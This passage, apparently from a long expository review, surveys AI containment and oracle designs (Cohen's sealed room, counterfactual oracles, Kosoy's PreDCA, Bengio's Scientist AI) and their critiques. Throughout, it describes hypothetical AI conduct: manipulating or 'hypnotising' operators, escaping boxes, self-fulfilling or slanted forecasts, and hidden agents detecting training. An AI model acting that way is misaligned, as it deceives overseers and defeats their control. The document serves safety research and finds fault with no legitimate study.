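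The theorem applies only in the limit. The simulators' hypotheses lose weight whenever they make a wrong prediction, so the simulators can cause trouble only a finite number of times. But a single time could be enough, and Dai wanted either a guarantee for every episode or a limit on the total damage. Cohen and colleagues answer only informally that they expect the agent to learn very early that opening the door ends its rewards, long before it knows enough about the outside world to make plans there. This is plausible for an agent that makes its own plans, but it doesn't help if the hypothesis that predicts its rewards is run by simulators who already have plans.

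The published design doesn't penalise computation time, and it penalises memory use only during episodes. A short program could therefore simulate a civilisation between episodes without incurring any extra penalty, as long as the instructions it leaves for the next episode fit on the small tape. The theorem still holds if its assumption does, because a hypothesis that will eventually mislead the agent isn't accurate about the whole future. But the theorem doesn't cover the episodes before the agent has settled on a benign hypothesis.

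#### An operator who gives full marks

Other comments noted that the agent gets rewards for answers that convince the operator in the room, whether or not they are correct. If the operator lists some symptoms and asks whether they need emergency treatment, the agent has a reason to say no, because leaving for the hospital would end the episode. Cohen agreed that the design suits only tasks that someone can judge without leaving the room. An operator could, for example, ask for a research proposal, test it outside, and come back better able to judge the next one.

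Dai thought that if episodes and answers were long enough, the agent's best strategy would almost certainly be something like hypnosis. It might persuade the operator of a worldview in which the AI deserves the highest score, and the operator might then spread that worldview. Cohen thought such a catastrophe unlikely because the agent wouldn't be choosing its words for their effects outside the room. Cohen also suggested that if an operator did come out hypnotised, the designers could add a second person to watch the first. Dai replied that blocking each form of manipulation as it appears gives the agent more chances to find a disastrous one.

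One reviewer argued that the design is safe only because the operator is easy to fool. An agent that can get full reward by flattery has no reason to try anything harder, the reviewer said, but if the operator resists, breaking out of the room may become easier. Cohen disagreed, saying the seal provides the safety. His planned room has a glass cell inside two layers of vacuum and concrete, with a metal cage to block radio signals, and the operator types by blocking laser beams. The reviewer still wouldn't trust it to hold a superintelligence, which might understand physics better than its builders do.

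### Oracles that get a reward only when nobody reads the answer

An oracle is an AI that only answers questions. It can still influence the world through people who read its answers, and an oracle rewarded for accuracy might give answers that make themselves come true. *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) proposes the counterfactual oracle. Before anyone sees the answer, a random process erases it with a small probability. If the answer survives, the oracle receives a reward of zero and shuts down before people read the answer. If the answer is erased, nobody reads it, and an automatic system scores the oracle once the actual outcome is known.

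Suppose the question is what value some quantity $F$ will have, such as a company's profit. The reward for answering $o$ is

$$R = I_E\, S(F, o)$$

where $I_E$ is 1 if the erasure happens and 0 if it doesn't. $S$ is a proper scoring rule, meaning that the best answer is always the expected value of $F$. One example is $-(F-o)^2$. The oracle can gain or lose only when the erasure happens, so its best answer is $\mathbb{E}(F \mid E)$, the expected value of $F$ given that nobody reads the answer. The answer then has no readers to affect, so the oracle can't make $F$ easier to predict by choosing its words. Escaping from its box would bring no reward either.

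Armstrong and O'Rourke tested the idea on 26 imaginary companies. If nobody sees the forecast, the companies make profits of 25, 24 and so on down to 0. If the public sees it, a company makes 70% of that profit plus 60% of whatever the oracle predicted. The figures for a company that would make 6 are:

| Oracle's answer | Who sees it | Actual profit |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Nobody | 6 |
| 6 | The public | 7.8 |
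| 10.5 | The public | 10.5 |

The oracle was a small neural network that learned only from erased answers. It learned to predict 6, and its error on those answers fell to zero, while its error on published answers stayed well above zero. An oracle scored on published answers would have learned to predict 10.5, which is accurate only because people believe it.

If people ask the oracle whether a medical treatment works, they have to be willing to test the treatment whenever an erasure happens. Otherwise the automatic system will have nothing to score. They also can't respond to an erasure by asking a second oracle the same question, because the first oracle would then be predicting a world in which people read the second one's answer. The design assumes there are no other oracles, and oracles that model one another could violate that assumption.

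Dai restated the proposal in machine-learning terms in *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes* (2019). Erased answers serve as training examples, and published answers are ordinary use. Whether to erase an answer is decided at random after the oracle has given it, so the oracle can't behave well in training and differently in use. Dai thought Armstrong and O'Rourke went too far in calling the design safe, partly because of simulators. Erasure removes the readers from the oracle's calculation, but simulators can influence an answer without reading it, just by supplying the value that the automatic system records. If the oracle assigns a 90% probability to being in a simulation whose operators will report a profit of 20, its best answer for the company above is 0.1 × 6 + 0.9 × 20 = 18.6. A hostile group on the real Earth that took control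 of the scoring could have the same effect.

### Rewarding only what the system's own activation causes

Agents that never meet can still cooperate, like the two copies in the prisoner's dilemma. *Acausal trade barriers*, an essay on one of Armstrong's ideas for AI control, describes an agent that values paperclips and another that values staples. Each can make either one of the item it values or ten of the item the other values. The agents are identical apart from their goals and locations, so each expects the other to choose as it does. Both therefore make ten of the other's item, and each gets ten of the item it values instead of one.

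Armstrong breaks this up by changing what each agent values. Suppose an event $X$ turns the paperclip agent on, and there is a tiny chance that it fails, perhaps because a button doesn't work. The agent's new utility is

$$p' = p - \mathbb{E}(p \mid \neg X)$$

where $p$ is the number of paperclips and $\neg X$ means that the agent never came on. The staple agent gets a matching rule. It can't see whether the button worked, so it makes the same choice either way.

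| What both agents do | Paperclips | Paperclips if the paperclip agent had never come on | New utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make ten of the other's item | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Make one of their own | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The agents no longer get credit for what the other does on their behalf, so each makes its own item. A commenter objected that anyone who writes the utility functions can obviously make the agents stop cooperating. Armstrong's formula does a little more than that, because it subtracts whatever the agent gains from the distant partner, and the designer doesn't need to know how much that is. Another commenter noticed that, as a side effect, an agent that wants credit for its own impact could replace other paperclip makers with its own subordinates.

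The barrier may fail if the agent may be in a simulation. The event that activates the agent then happens inside the simulation, where the simulators can see it. Anything they do in response counts as an effect of the agent's activation, so the agent has a reason to please them.

One remedy is to multiply the agent's utility in each possible world by a factor for how realistic that world is. Suppose the agent gives a 90% probability to being simulated, and simulated worlds get a factor of 1/1,000. The real world then has a weight of 0.1 in its decisions and the simulated ones 0.0009, so the agent acts almost entirely for the real world. However, an agent that really is in a simulation will neglect what happens there. The remedy also fails against simulators powerful enough to produce a whole realistic universe. If an oracle learns from examples, stating in the question that the oracle is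 the machine in this particular box isn't enough, because simulators can put the same words into the simulated question.

If the agent can't influence the realism factor, it makes the same choices as an agent that considers simulations a thousand times less likely. But if someone asks the first agent whether it is in a simulation, it will still say that it probably is.

### Predictors that ignore their own effects

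In *Underspecification of Oracle AI*, Rubi and Johannes call an oracle consequence-blind if it ignores the effects of its predictions when choosing which one to make. Their example is a trusted oracle that forecasts the stock market. People buy if it predicts a rise and sell if it predicts a fall, so either forecast would move prices in the predicted direction and prove right. An oracle that considers these effects has to choose between the two forecasts somehow, while one that ignores them has only one forecast to make.

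An oracle's choice among self-fulfilling predictions depends on what it learned to do. Suppose that announcing an 80% chance of some event makes the chance 80%, and announcing 30% makes it 30%. An oracle that maximises its expected score will announce 80%, because the outcome is then easier to predict. One that only reports its honest estimate has no reason to prefer either. Ordinary training data contain no cases in which the forecast changed the outcome, so both oracles would do equally well in training. Rubi and Johannes think the honest one is somewhat more likely to emerge because it needs less calculation. *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024), which proposes zero-sum competition between predictors as a remedy, points out that a model can learn to search for the prediction with the best expected score, even if nobody trained it on the effects of its predictions. *Superintelligent Agents Pose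 Catastrophic Risks* (2025) also concedes that a purely predictive AI could choose among self-fulfilling prophecies.

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) describes a more recent approach, in which the predictor can model agents and forecast the effects of its own published answers. Those effects never feed back into the current training run, so training doesn't favour a predictor for having useful effects. To avoid a forecast that depends on itself, the predictor treats the published answer as fixed from outside and works out what would follow. For the company above, it could report that publishing 6 will lead to a profit of 7.8, but people still have to decide which answer to publish.

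*Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory* (2026) removes the oracle's choice in another way, by having it answer with a set of values. If the answer has no effect on the outcome, the set contains only the usual single estimate.

### Lacking a belief and acting as if it were false

An oracle can be made to disregard its readers in two ways. Its designers can remove from its world model the fact that anyone will read its answers. Or they can let it know that thousands of people will read them, but reward it only for describing the case in which its answer is erased before anyone reads it. If asked how many people will read its answer, either oracle will say none, but only the first believes this.

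The difference matters if the second oracle has goals beyond its reward for the current question. Rubi and Johannes compare it to a person asked whether Harry Potter or Superman would win a fight. The question is about a fictional world, but the person may choose an answer to impress their friends. In the same way, an oracle that also values its future scores could slant a forecast about the erased world so that its real users ask easier questions next time, while an oracle that doesn't know it has readers can't plan this.

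Rubi and Johannes would therefore prefer an oracle that lacks the belief, but they think it would be much harder to build. Engineers would have to find and remove everything the oracle knows about its own role, or censor its training data so thoroughly that it could never work out that role. Even the fact that machines can make predictions might be enough of a clue. Yudkowsky's AI that must not know what is in the basement has the same difficulty. One commenter preferred unusual goals to unusual gaps in knowledge, because an intelligent system is likely to find and fill the gaps. But a goal that ignores the readers isn't easy to instil either. In the discussion of Dai's essay, one participant concluded that training would have to produce a rather unnatural kind of agent, one that pretends it can't influence the correct answer even when it can.

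The sealed-room agent is supposed to believe, correctly, that nothing it does outside the room can raise its reward. One reviewer asked whether the room has to work, or whether the agent only has to believe that it does. A false belief would produce the same behaviour until the agent saw evidence against it. Cohen and colleagues also describe a variant in which the operator bets on future events after talking to the agent, and the agent's score depends on how well the bets turn out. The agent predicts the record of those events without taking its own actions into account, so it can't form the dangerous hypothesis that it could rig them. Without the sealed room, however, it would still have a reason to replace the operator with someone better at betting.

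None of this removes simulator hypotheses. A belief about readers is dangerous because it gives the system a reason to manipulate them, so a designer can remove either the belief or the reason. A simulator hypothesis changes the forecast itself, even when the system has no wish to influence anyone. The oracle that answered 18.6 was giving its best estimate.

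## Searching each hypothesis for agents and discarding it

A designer who worries about simulator hypotheses could try to find and delete them. A reader suggested something similar in response to Kosoy in an older online discussion of the malign prior. Kosoy had described an AI that learns its goals by watching a person. Simulators could show it a creature that looks and behaves like a person but wants what the simulators want, and the AI would learn to serve them. The reader answered that simulators can mislead only the copies of the AI that they run themselves, so if every copy assumes that it isn't in a simulation, the real AI will learn from a real person. The reply was that simulation hypotheses are hard to filter out because it is unclear how to specify them, and the reader conceded the point.

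Kosoy's later work is the most developed attempt at such a specification. It includes both a theory of which programs a hypothetical universe runs and a procedure for finding hostile agents among those programs.

### Hypotheses without a pointer

Under the universal prior, simulators gain weight by shortening the pointer. The hypotheses in *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* (Kosoy and Appel, 2021) have no pointer. They describe a universe as a physicist would, without referring to an observer.

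They illustrate the difference with a towel thrown over a camera. If a predictor's hypotheses are about pixels, "physics changes when every pixel goes black" is only slightly longer than "physics never changes", so the predictor has to give it significant weight. In a description of the whole universe, the same idea would be extremely complicated, because it would have to define one particular camera in terms of particles, then change the laws of nature whenever something covered that camera.

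The agent still has to compare each hypothesis with what it sees. In Daniel Filan's interview *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy* (2022), Kosoy explains that the agent knows its own source code and looks for places where the hypothetical universe runs it. Suppose an AI controls a traffic signal using the lamp-post camera. Its program takes the footage so far and returns "red" or "green". If something in the hypothetical universe runs this program on footage of a grey car, the hypothesis predicts that the AI will see a grey car.

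Kosoy told Filan that a shorter pointer might save simulators a hundred bits under an ordinary simplicity prior. Without a pointer to shorten, they lose this advantage. They also gain nothing by explaining why the observer is a machine rather than a cloud of dust, because the AI assumes from the start that it is a running copy of its own program.

Running more copies of a simulation doesn't help the agents running it either. Kosoy argues that the number of copies isn't well defined. Two servers in different rooms look like two copies, but it is unclear whether a single server that computes every byte twice to catch errors counts as one or two. In her theory, all that matters is whether a universe runs the program on a given input, so a trillion identical simulations count the same as one.

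Kosoy and Appel write that simulators could still attack such an agent, but that simulation hypotheses should no longer be overwhelmingly more likely than the true one. Their theory also makes simulators easier to look for, because simulators have to run a physicalist AI's program to influence it, whereas under the universal prior they only have to output the right footage.

### Which programs does a universe run?

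An "infra-Bayesian" agent can represent its uncertainty with a set of probability distributions and choose the action with the best worst case. Suppose the agent knows only that a pedestrian will step out with a probability between 10% and 40%. A red light causes a loss of 1 unit from delay, and a green light causes a loss of 5 units if somebody steps out. The worst-case expected loss for green is 0.4 × 5 = 2, which is greater than 1, so the agent chooses red.

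The agent is also uncertain about what programs output, so each hypothesis is a joint belief about the physical world and the outputs of all programs. Kosoy and Appel need sets of distributions because, with an ordinary Bayesian belief, the theory would imply that nearly every program is always running.

The bridge transform takes such a joint belief and computes which programs the universe is running. Suppose there are only two programs, A and B, and each outputs 0 or 1. The outputs could be 00, 01, 10 or 11, with A's written first. A screen displays A's output, and nothing in the physical world depends on B's. If the screen shows 1, only 10 and 11 remain possible. A's output is 1 in both, so this set records that the universe runs A, while B's output is still open.

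The bridge transform adds a set like this to the description of each possible world. To test whether a set is allowed, it swaps the outputs for others in the set and checks that the original hypothesis still permits the same physical state. In the example, B's output can change while the screen shows 1, but A's can't.

The physical world may depend on a program only some of the time. Suppose a program in a driver's brain outputs 1 for "brake" and 0 for "carry on". On some hypothesis the car stops with probability 0.9 if the output is 1 and 0.2 if it is 0. Kosoy and Appel prove that, for a single program whose output is completely uncertain,

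$$\text{greatest possible probability that the program is not running} = 1 - d_{TV}$$

where $d_{TV}$ is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any event. Here it is 0.7, so the universe runs the program with a probability of at least 70%. If the car behaved the same either way, the hypothesis would give no reason to think that the program was running.

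The bridge transform gives only a lower bound on the set of programs a universe is running, because a more detailed description of the same universe might reveal more of them. Kosoy's example is that something smaller than quantum fields might encode people we don't know about. So a filter built on the transform can detect an agent that a hypothesis definitely runs, but can't rule out others.

In *A short critique of Vanessa Kosoy's PreDCA*, Martín Soto identified an error in the other direction. One program searches for a proof that some set of axioms is contradictory, and another searches for a proof that it is consistent. If one succeeds, the other must fail. If the universe runs only one of them, changing the output of the other would still change what the universe looks like, so the transform may count both as running. Soto concludes that the transform finds the programs whose outputs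 the universe contains information about, which isn't quite what the filter needs. He doubts anyone can fix this without substantially changing the theory.

### How hard is a result to match by chance?

The bridge transform produces programs, and the filter then has to decide which of them are agents. The tests based on observed behaviour compare an agent's actions with what a goal would predict. Kosoy instead asks how likely a randomly chosen policy would be to do at least as well:

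$$g = -\log_2 \Pr_{\pi \sim \xi}\big[L(\pi) \le L(G^*)\big]$$

$G^*$ is the policy the program follows, $L$ is the expected loss, and $\xi$ is the distribution of the random policies.

Suppose a driver passes ten crossings. At each she can brake or carry on, and one choice is right. Under the random policies, a fair coin flip decides each choice. The loss is the number of wrong choices.

| Right choices | Share of random policies that do as well | $g$ |
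|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1/1,024 | 10 bits |
| 9 | 11/1,024 | 6.5 bits |
| 5 | 638/1,024 | 0.7 bits |

To infer a program's goal, Kosoy gives each candidate goal a probability proportional to $2^{\,g-K}$, where $K$ is the goal's description length and $g$ is calculated for that goal. A goal therefore gets a high probability if its description is short and the program achieves it much better than chance.

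A commenter worried that the measure would favour the absurd goal of acting exactly as this brain does. Suppose the driver makes the right choice at 90% of 3,000 crossings. The goal of crossing safely takes 20 bits to describe and has a $g$ of about 1,600, for a net score of about 1,580. A program that reproduces her choices exactly, including the mistakes, takes 1,000 bits. Only one random policy in $2^{3000}$ makes all the same choices, so the goal of copying them has a $g$ of 3,000 and a higher net score of 2,000.

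Kosoy and Appel suggest drawing the random policies from a simplicity prior, which would probably solve this. A program drawn from that prior would reproduce the driver's choices with a probability of at least about $2^{-1000}$, so the $g$ of the copying goal is at most about 1,000 bits, which the goal's own length cancels. But the simplicity prior also lowers the score of an agent whose goal a short rule can achieve. If a 50-bit rule crosses at least as safely as the driver, her $g$ for safe crossing is at most about 50 bits.

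In *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023), Kosoy acknowledges that any policy perfectly achieves the goal of following that policy, but she rejects Armstrong and Mindermann's conclusion that behaviour can't reveal an agent's goals. Her measure can rule out some of their alternative descriptions because it assumes that agents tend to be good at achieving their own goals.

### Finding and sorting the AI's precursors

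In 2022 Kosoy combined these parts into an alignment protocol called PreDCA, for "precursor detection, classification and assistance". For each hypothesis, the AI looks for precursors, which are agents that could have stopped the AI's program from ever running by following some policy. It then classifies each precursor as benign, irrelevant or malign.

On the lamp-post street, the results might look like this:

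| Agent in the hypothesis | Could it have prevented the AI? | Class |
|---|---|---|
| The engineer who built the AI | Yes, by taking another job | Benign |
| A dog that nearly bit her on her first day | Yes, by biting harder | Irrelevant |
| A driver who first passes after the AI is switched on | No | Not a precursor |
| The operators of a simulation that contains the street | Yes, by leaving their computer off | Malign |

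The AI discards every hypothesis that contains a malign precursor. For each remaining hypothesis, it works out what the benign precursors want. It could then combine their goals into a single utility function, or choose its policy by a vote in which each hypothesis is weighted in proportion to its prior probability. If the AI later changes what people want, the result stays the same, because only the people as they were before the change count as precursors.

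The filter has to keep hypotheses that contain humans, because otherwise the AI would have nobody to assist. It removes only hypotheses about hostile creators and doesn't look for other agents, such as drivers, so the AI can still predict traffic using detailed models of people.

The definition of a precursor has a technical problem. If the engineer certainly builds the AI under a hypothesis, then supposing that she doesn't contradicts the hypothesis, and the counterfactual is undefined. Kosoy proposes using a slightly vaguer version of the hypothesis that leaves open whether she builds it.

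The classifier is less developed. Kosoy suggested building it by combining the agency measure, how much computing power each agent uses, a rough model of human brains from neuroscience, and what people know about other AI systems. She had no concrete plan for doing this, and named that as one of her main concerns.

Misses let simulators through, but false alarms may be just as serious, because the filter discards whole hypotheses. Most people who ever lived might qualify as precursors of a modern AI. Suppose the true hypothesis contains 1,000 precursors, and the classifier independently has a one-in-a-thousand chance of mistaking each for a malign agent. The filter would then have a 63% chance of discarding the true hypothesis, and no later evidence could bring it back.

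Kosoy therefore proposed narrowing the search to the AI's user. The AI would measure how quickly and completely each precursor's actions affect what the AI observes, and vice versa. Somebody typing at its keyboard sees every word it prints and answers within seconds, while a distant ancestor can't react to it. The AI would count as its user either the closest precursor by this measure or any precursor whose closeness exceeds some threshold.

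The last step, combining people's goals, is subject to a restriction that Kosoy and Appel call the monotonicity principle. The agent can never be sure that a program isn't running, and it plans for the worst case, so it can't usefully prefer that a program not run. A physicalist agent must therefore treat the destruction of everything as the worst possible outcome, though people can easily imagine worse fates. Kosoy called this the strongest objection to the theory. She and Appel guess that the problem would rarely matter in practice, since an AI that has to choose between destroying everything and something worse has probably gone wrong already.

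The protocol also does little to contain the AI. Once the AI is confident that it has found the right people and understood their goals, it has no reason to obey them beyond what those goals require. Kosoy listed this as a weakness too, though she thought good tools for inspecting the AI's reasoning might reduce the danger.

### Simulators built to pass the filter

Soto thought simulators could imitate whatever the classifier treats as human. The classifier would need a very precise model of human thinking to distinguish simulators from humans, and it could use only the brain's computations, not its physical make-up. His main worry was that the AI has to search an enormous set of hypotheses to find the true one, and that its designers would then rely on approximate methods to remove the dangerous ones. Other alignment proposals have the same problem, and he saw no reason to expect it to be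 easier here.

In a discussion with Kosoy, he applied this to the threshold for users. Simulators control everything in their simulation, so they might arrange for themselves to pass the threshold and for the real user to fail it. Kosoy replied that they don't have this much freedom, because their simulation has to match everything the AI can observe, or the data will rule it out. It therefore has to include the AI and the user answering each other at the normal speed.

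Soto pointed out that the AI doesn't know every detail of its surroundings, so simulators could alter something it hasn't observed, perhaps inside the user's brain, to make information take slightly longer to travel between the user and the AI. Kosoy answered that a slight delay would still keep the user within the threshold. If the threshold is one second and the user normally responds in half a second, the simulators would have to double the response time to reach it, without the AI noticing.

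She was more concerned about a crude simulation of the user. Simulators might reproduce what the user types without running anything detailed enough to count as an agent, and the AI would then overlook the user. She suggested extending the definition of an agent to cover crude versions. But anything good enough to fool the AI might have to be an agent with similar goals, which would solve the problem without a new definition. She thought settling this would require more mathematics.

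Soto still doubted that any procedure designed by humans could remove every attack from such a large set of hypotheses. Kosoy compared the task to cryptography. There are countless ways to attack a code, but some protocols resist all of them, assuming certain problems are hard to compute. She hoped to turn her informal arguments into a theorem of the same kind.

Another reader asked about agents that arise in the methods the AI uses to search for better hypotheses. Filtering the hypotheses wouldn't remove these agents. Kosoy answered that the AI should use a learning algorithm that has been proven, or at least conjectured with good reason, to find the correct hypothesis with high probability. The filter's safety then also depends on the learning algorithm, and a neural network trained by present methods has no such guarantee.

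Kosoy has also suggested that the filter may be unnecessary. In 1976 the economist Robert Aumann proved that two rational people who start with the same prior can't knowingly disagree about the probability of an event. Kosoy conjectures that a similar theorem holds for physicalist agents that share a universe and can see what the others see. A simulation detailed enough to fool the AI indefinitely also contains the user, who should find the simulation hypothesis equally plausible. The AI would then believe it was in a simulation only if its user ought to believe it too.

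The theorem may also require the AI and the user to have similar goals. Kosoy noticed that this could make the argument circular, because the protocol is supposed to give the AI the user's goals. The theorem might not cover a crude simulation of the user.

### What has been proved, and the work since

Kosoy and Appel prove that the bridge transform always exists, leaves the original beliefs about physics and programs unchanged, and gives sensible results as descriptions become more detailed. They also show that when an agent is separate from its surroundings, their way of evaluating policies agrees with the usual one. These results cover only finite sets of programs and physical states.

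The 2021 theory gives no guarantee about how well a physicalist agent learns and does not define its simplicity prior. Kosoy told Filan that she expected simple guarantees for cases where the agent can find out which universe it is in through a harmless experiment. Without such an experiment, an irreversible mistake could end the learning before the agent knows enough to avoid it. Nobody has proved the agreement theorem or shown that PreDCA removes simulators.

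The filter is also impractical to run. If each program outputs one bit, ten programs have 1,024 possible combinations of outputs. The bridge transform operates on sets of these combinations, and there are $2^{1024}$ such sets. A useful version would need shortcuts that keep the guarantees.

*The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* renamed the protocol Physicalist Superimitation and described it as "hypothesized". None of the posts Kosoy has listed since then has physicalism in its title, though her *Learning-theoretic agenda reading list* has a section on "Formal Computational Realism". Her two papers from 2025 are about the underlying learning theory. One, with Appel as first author, gives bounds on how much an agent loses by having to learn when its models assign a set of probability distributions to each decision. The other, as Kosoy summarises it, studies predictors that may give several answers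 at once.

In *Mathematical theory of bounded learning agents*, Kosoy asks for money to hire a third researcher at the Computational Rational Agents Laboratory, which consists of her and Appel. The request raised nothing; the laboratory had spent about $400,000 in the previous year. She calls Physicalist Superimitation "one candidate approach" and lists the laboratory's main subjects as how learners can exploit the way complex things are built from simpler parts, how agents reason about their own thinking, and how several agents can learn about one another.

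Kosoy has since called the protocol computational superimitation, and says she hopes to build a superintelligence based on it or a descendant of it. She says the theory must first be much more developed, and researchers must check its assumptions against physics, cognitive science and evolutionary biology and test them on small models. Even then, she would go ahead only if other projects were about to build an unaligned superintelligence and refused to pause. She supports a worldwide moratorium that would apply to her own group, but without one she doesn't promise to wait for academic consensus.

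## World models built without goals or without data about people

The AI in Kosoy's protocol is an agent that serves a user. Other researchers would rather build a powerful predictor that has no goals. Two claims about such a predictor are easy to confuse, though either can be true without the other. The first is that the predictor isn't an agent, so nothing selects its forecasts for their effects. The second is that its world model contains no agents.

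| | No agents in the world model | Agents in the world model |
|---|---|---|
| The system has no goal | A context tree that forecasts the lamp-post camera | A predictor of chess moves that estimates each player's skill |
| The system pursues a goal | The program that exploited the rock-paper-scissors player | AIXI |

The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio has proposed a predictor that has no goals but has a world model containing many agents. Thane Ruthenis, an alignment researcher, has proposed one that also has no goals and might leave out agents.

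### Explaining what people write

Bengio et al. described "Scientist AI" in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*. They divide agency into intelligence, affordances (the ability to affect the world) and goal-directedness, and argue that an AI needs all three to escape human control. Scientist AI would be as intelligent as possible but have no goals, and its only outputs would be probabilities.

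The Scientist AI proposed by Bengio and colleagues has two parts, a world model and an inference machine. The world model proposes theories, which are networks of statements linked by cause and effect, and gives more weight to theories that are shorter and explain the data better. The inference machine is a neural network that takes a question and returns the probability of an answer, averaged over the theories. Computing the exact average would take far too long, so the network learns to approximate it, partly from examples that the world model generates. Bengio and colleagues compare this to Go, where the rules fit on a page but playing well takes a large network, which can train on as many games as the rules can generate.

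A language model trained on text learns what people tend to write, including their mistakes and lies. Scientist AI would instead treat "someone wrote X" as an event to explain. One possible cause is that X is true, and another is that the writer wanted something.

Scientist AI has to model a driver's motives to learn about a traffic light from what the driver wrote. Suppose a car crashes at the lamp-post crossing and the driver writes that the light was green. Half of the crashes there happen on green. Drivers write "green" 95% of the time when the light was green and, to avoid blame, 60% of the time when it was red. An imitator would learn that drivers write "green" after 77.5% of crashes. Scientist AI would calculate that the light really was green with a probability of 0.475/0.775, or 61%. If it didn't account for people avoiding blame, and assumed that only 5% of drivers with a red light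 would write "green", it would calculate a probability of 95%.

### Could the predictor acquire goals anyway?

Bengio and colleagues give several reasons why this predictor shouldn't become an agent:

- Training uses fixed data and changes only the network's own parameters, so it never rewards an effect on the world.
- Each question has one correct probability, which leaves no room to choose an answer for its effects. The exception is a question that assumes something impossible, for which every answer fits equally well, so the designers have to reject such questions.
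- The system keeps no memory between questions, so it can't follow a plan from one to the next.
- Users can ask about a world in which nobody sees the answer, as with the counterfactual oracle.
- A theory with a hidden agenda takes more bits to describe. Ten extra bits divide its prior probability by 1,024.

The last argument is a reply to Christiano's malign prior argument, but it doesn't count against the simulators he describes, because their goals arise through evolution and so add no bits to the hypothesis's description length.

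The inference machine's limited computing power gives a better reply. The machine can't work out what a theory predicts if doing so takes too much computation, so such a theory will seem to fit the data badly. This is why the system would use chemistry for large molecules even though quantum physics is more accurate. A theory that has to run a whole universe before it reaches the lamp-post would seem to fit very badly. The effect resembles that of a speed prior and has the same gap, because a theory could include reasoning about simulators without running their universe.

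In the online discussion of *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, one critic thought the paper distinguished too sharply between agents and predictors. The critic argued that a network trained to grade chess moves would become a chess player if someone simply relabelled its outputs as "moves" instead of "classifications". The critic also expected a powerful predictor to form hypotheses about itself, and thought that asking it about a world where nobody sees its answer would fail if several systems colluded.

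The critic also objected that several world models might fit the data but give different answers to everything the data leave open. A superintelligent system could choose among them without anyone noticing. An exact Bayesian average would remove this choice, because it includes all the models. But the system only approximates that average, and Bengio and colleagues concede that the system may miss good theories. They compare searching for theories to looking for every mountain in the world with poor eyesight and an altimeter.

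A defender replied that training methods lie on a spectrum. At one end is a system that takes many actions a second for years and learns from a company's share price. Language models trained by reinforcement learning are far from that end, since their tasks are shorter and less closely tied to the world. At the other end are systems whose training depends only on their outputs, not on what the outputs cause. A competent system at the first end is almost certainly a powerful agent, but the defender saw no reason to expect the same at the other end. The critic agreed that the proposals probably push away from agency, but thought they would fail against superhuman abilities.

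Another commenter pointed out that less agentic methods may need more computing power to reach the same ability, which might bring some of the agency back. As an extreme example, one could pick weights at random until a network predicted well. That method never rewards an outcome, but few people would consider it safer. Nobody in the discussion knew how to calculate the net effect.

A third commenter argued that the system is an agent if people plan to run the experiments it suggests. The defender answered that an agent selects its outputs to bring about some outcome, so they depend on what people will do with them. Setting aside self-fulfilling predictions, the defender said, a predictor's answer depends only on what is true, whatever its users plan to do. Kenton and colleagues' test of agency makes much the same distinction.

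People can still make an agent out of the predictor by repeatedly asking it what somebody with a certain goal would do next, carrying out the answer and reporting the result back to it. Bengio and colleagues would use a second copy of the predictor as a guardrail that estimates the harm an answer might do and blocks the answer if the risk is too high.

### LawZero's safety case

Bengio founded a nonprofit, LawZero, to develop the system. In *The Scientist AI*, Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues describe its guiding principle as separating even deep understanding from any preference about how the world turns out. In July 2026, LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* announced a formal safety argument, *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*.

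The new version labels every record in the training data. Measurements, proofs and the results of computations count as facts. Nearly everything else counts as a communication act, with its source and date. For example, the data would record that the Flat Earth Society's website said in 2025 that the Earth is constantly accelerating upward, and the predictor would have to infer whether the claim is true. Training must consider the truth of each such claim as a possible cause of somebody making it. Users then ask about the claim in the format for facts, so that the answer is about the world and not about what people would say. The paper lists what the labelling must achieve but gives no algorithm.

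The predictor can answer at once or break the question into parts. If $z$ stands for the possible explanations, the two methods should agree:

$$P(X) = \sum_z P(z)\,P(X \mid z)$$

Suppose the driver is at fault in 5% of crashes on green and 80% of crashes on red. If there is a 61% chance that the light was green, the probability that the driver was at fault is 0.61 × 0.05 + 0.39 × 0.80, or about 34%. A predictor that gives 10% when asked directly is inconsistent. *Latent Coherence* (2026) points out that such a predictor's answers depend on how someone divides up the question. Training penalises these inconsistencies, so a false explanation that seems plausible at each step should be hard to maintain.

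#### How likely is a dangerous predictor?

The central theorem concerns predictors that are still imperfect. It calls a predictor dangerous if, even with the guardrail, using it multiplies the odds of some specified harm by more than a set factor, compared with a system that never answers. The theorem groups predictors by how well they score in training and gives the bound

$$\Pr(\text{training produces a dangerous predictor}) \le C \times R$$

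$R$ is the largest share of dangerous predictors among randomly initialised ones with about the same score. $C$ is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. If $R$ is one in a billion and $C$ is a thousand, the probability that training produces a dangerous predictor is at most one in a million.

The proof is short, and the main question is whether $R$ and $C$ are small. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* argues that serious harm requires many coordinated mistakes. In its example, a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot might have to approve 100 dangerous replies to each of 100 users to harm them all. If one predictor in a hundred makes any given mistake, and the mistakes are independent, the share that makes all 10,000 is $10^{-20{,}000}$. Bengio argues similarly in *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK* that agentic predictors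 are an exponentially small fraction of the space of possible predictors.

The paper's theorem doesn't assume independence, and independence is doubtful here. A predictor that wrongly predicts that flattery is harmless could approve all 10,000 replies because of that one error. If one predictor in a thousand makes this error, $R$ is at least one in a thousand. According to the paper, nobody can calculate $R$ or $C$ in practice. Researchers could show that $R$ is large by finding many dangerous predictors with similar scores, but failing to find any wouldn't show that $R$ is small.

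The argument that $C$ is small assumes that training contains no signal about the effects of answers, so only accidental correlations could favour dangerous predictors. A hidden agent would still benefit from knowing when it was in training, and researchers at LawZero found that ordinary language models may be able to tell. They disturbed the internal activity of models with 8 to 32 billion parameters during one sentence, either by masking part of it or by adding noise, and then asked the models which sentence it was. The models identified it easily, often with perfect accuracy. Engineers have used such masking during training, so a model might recognise training even if nothing in the text revealed it. LawZero doesn't plan to build its predictor from an existing language model, but a lack of memory between questions wouldn't remove this clue.

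#### What if the best explanation is a malicious agent?

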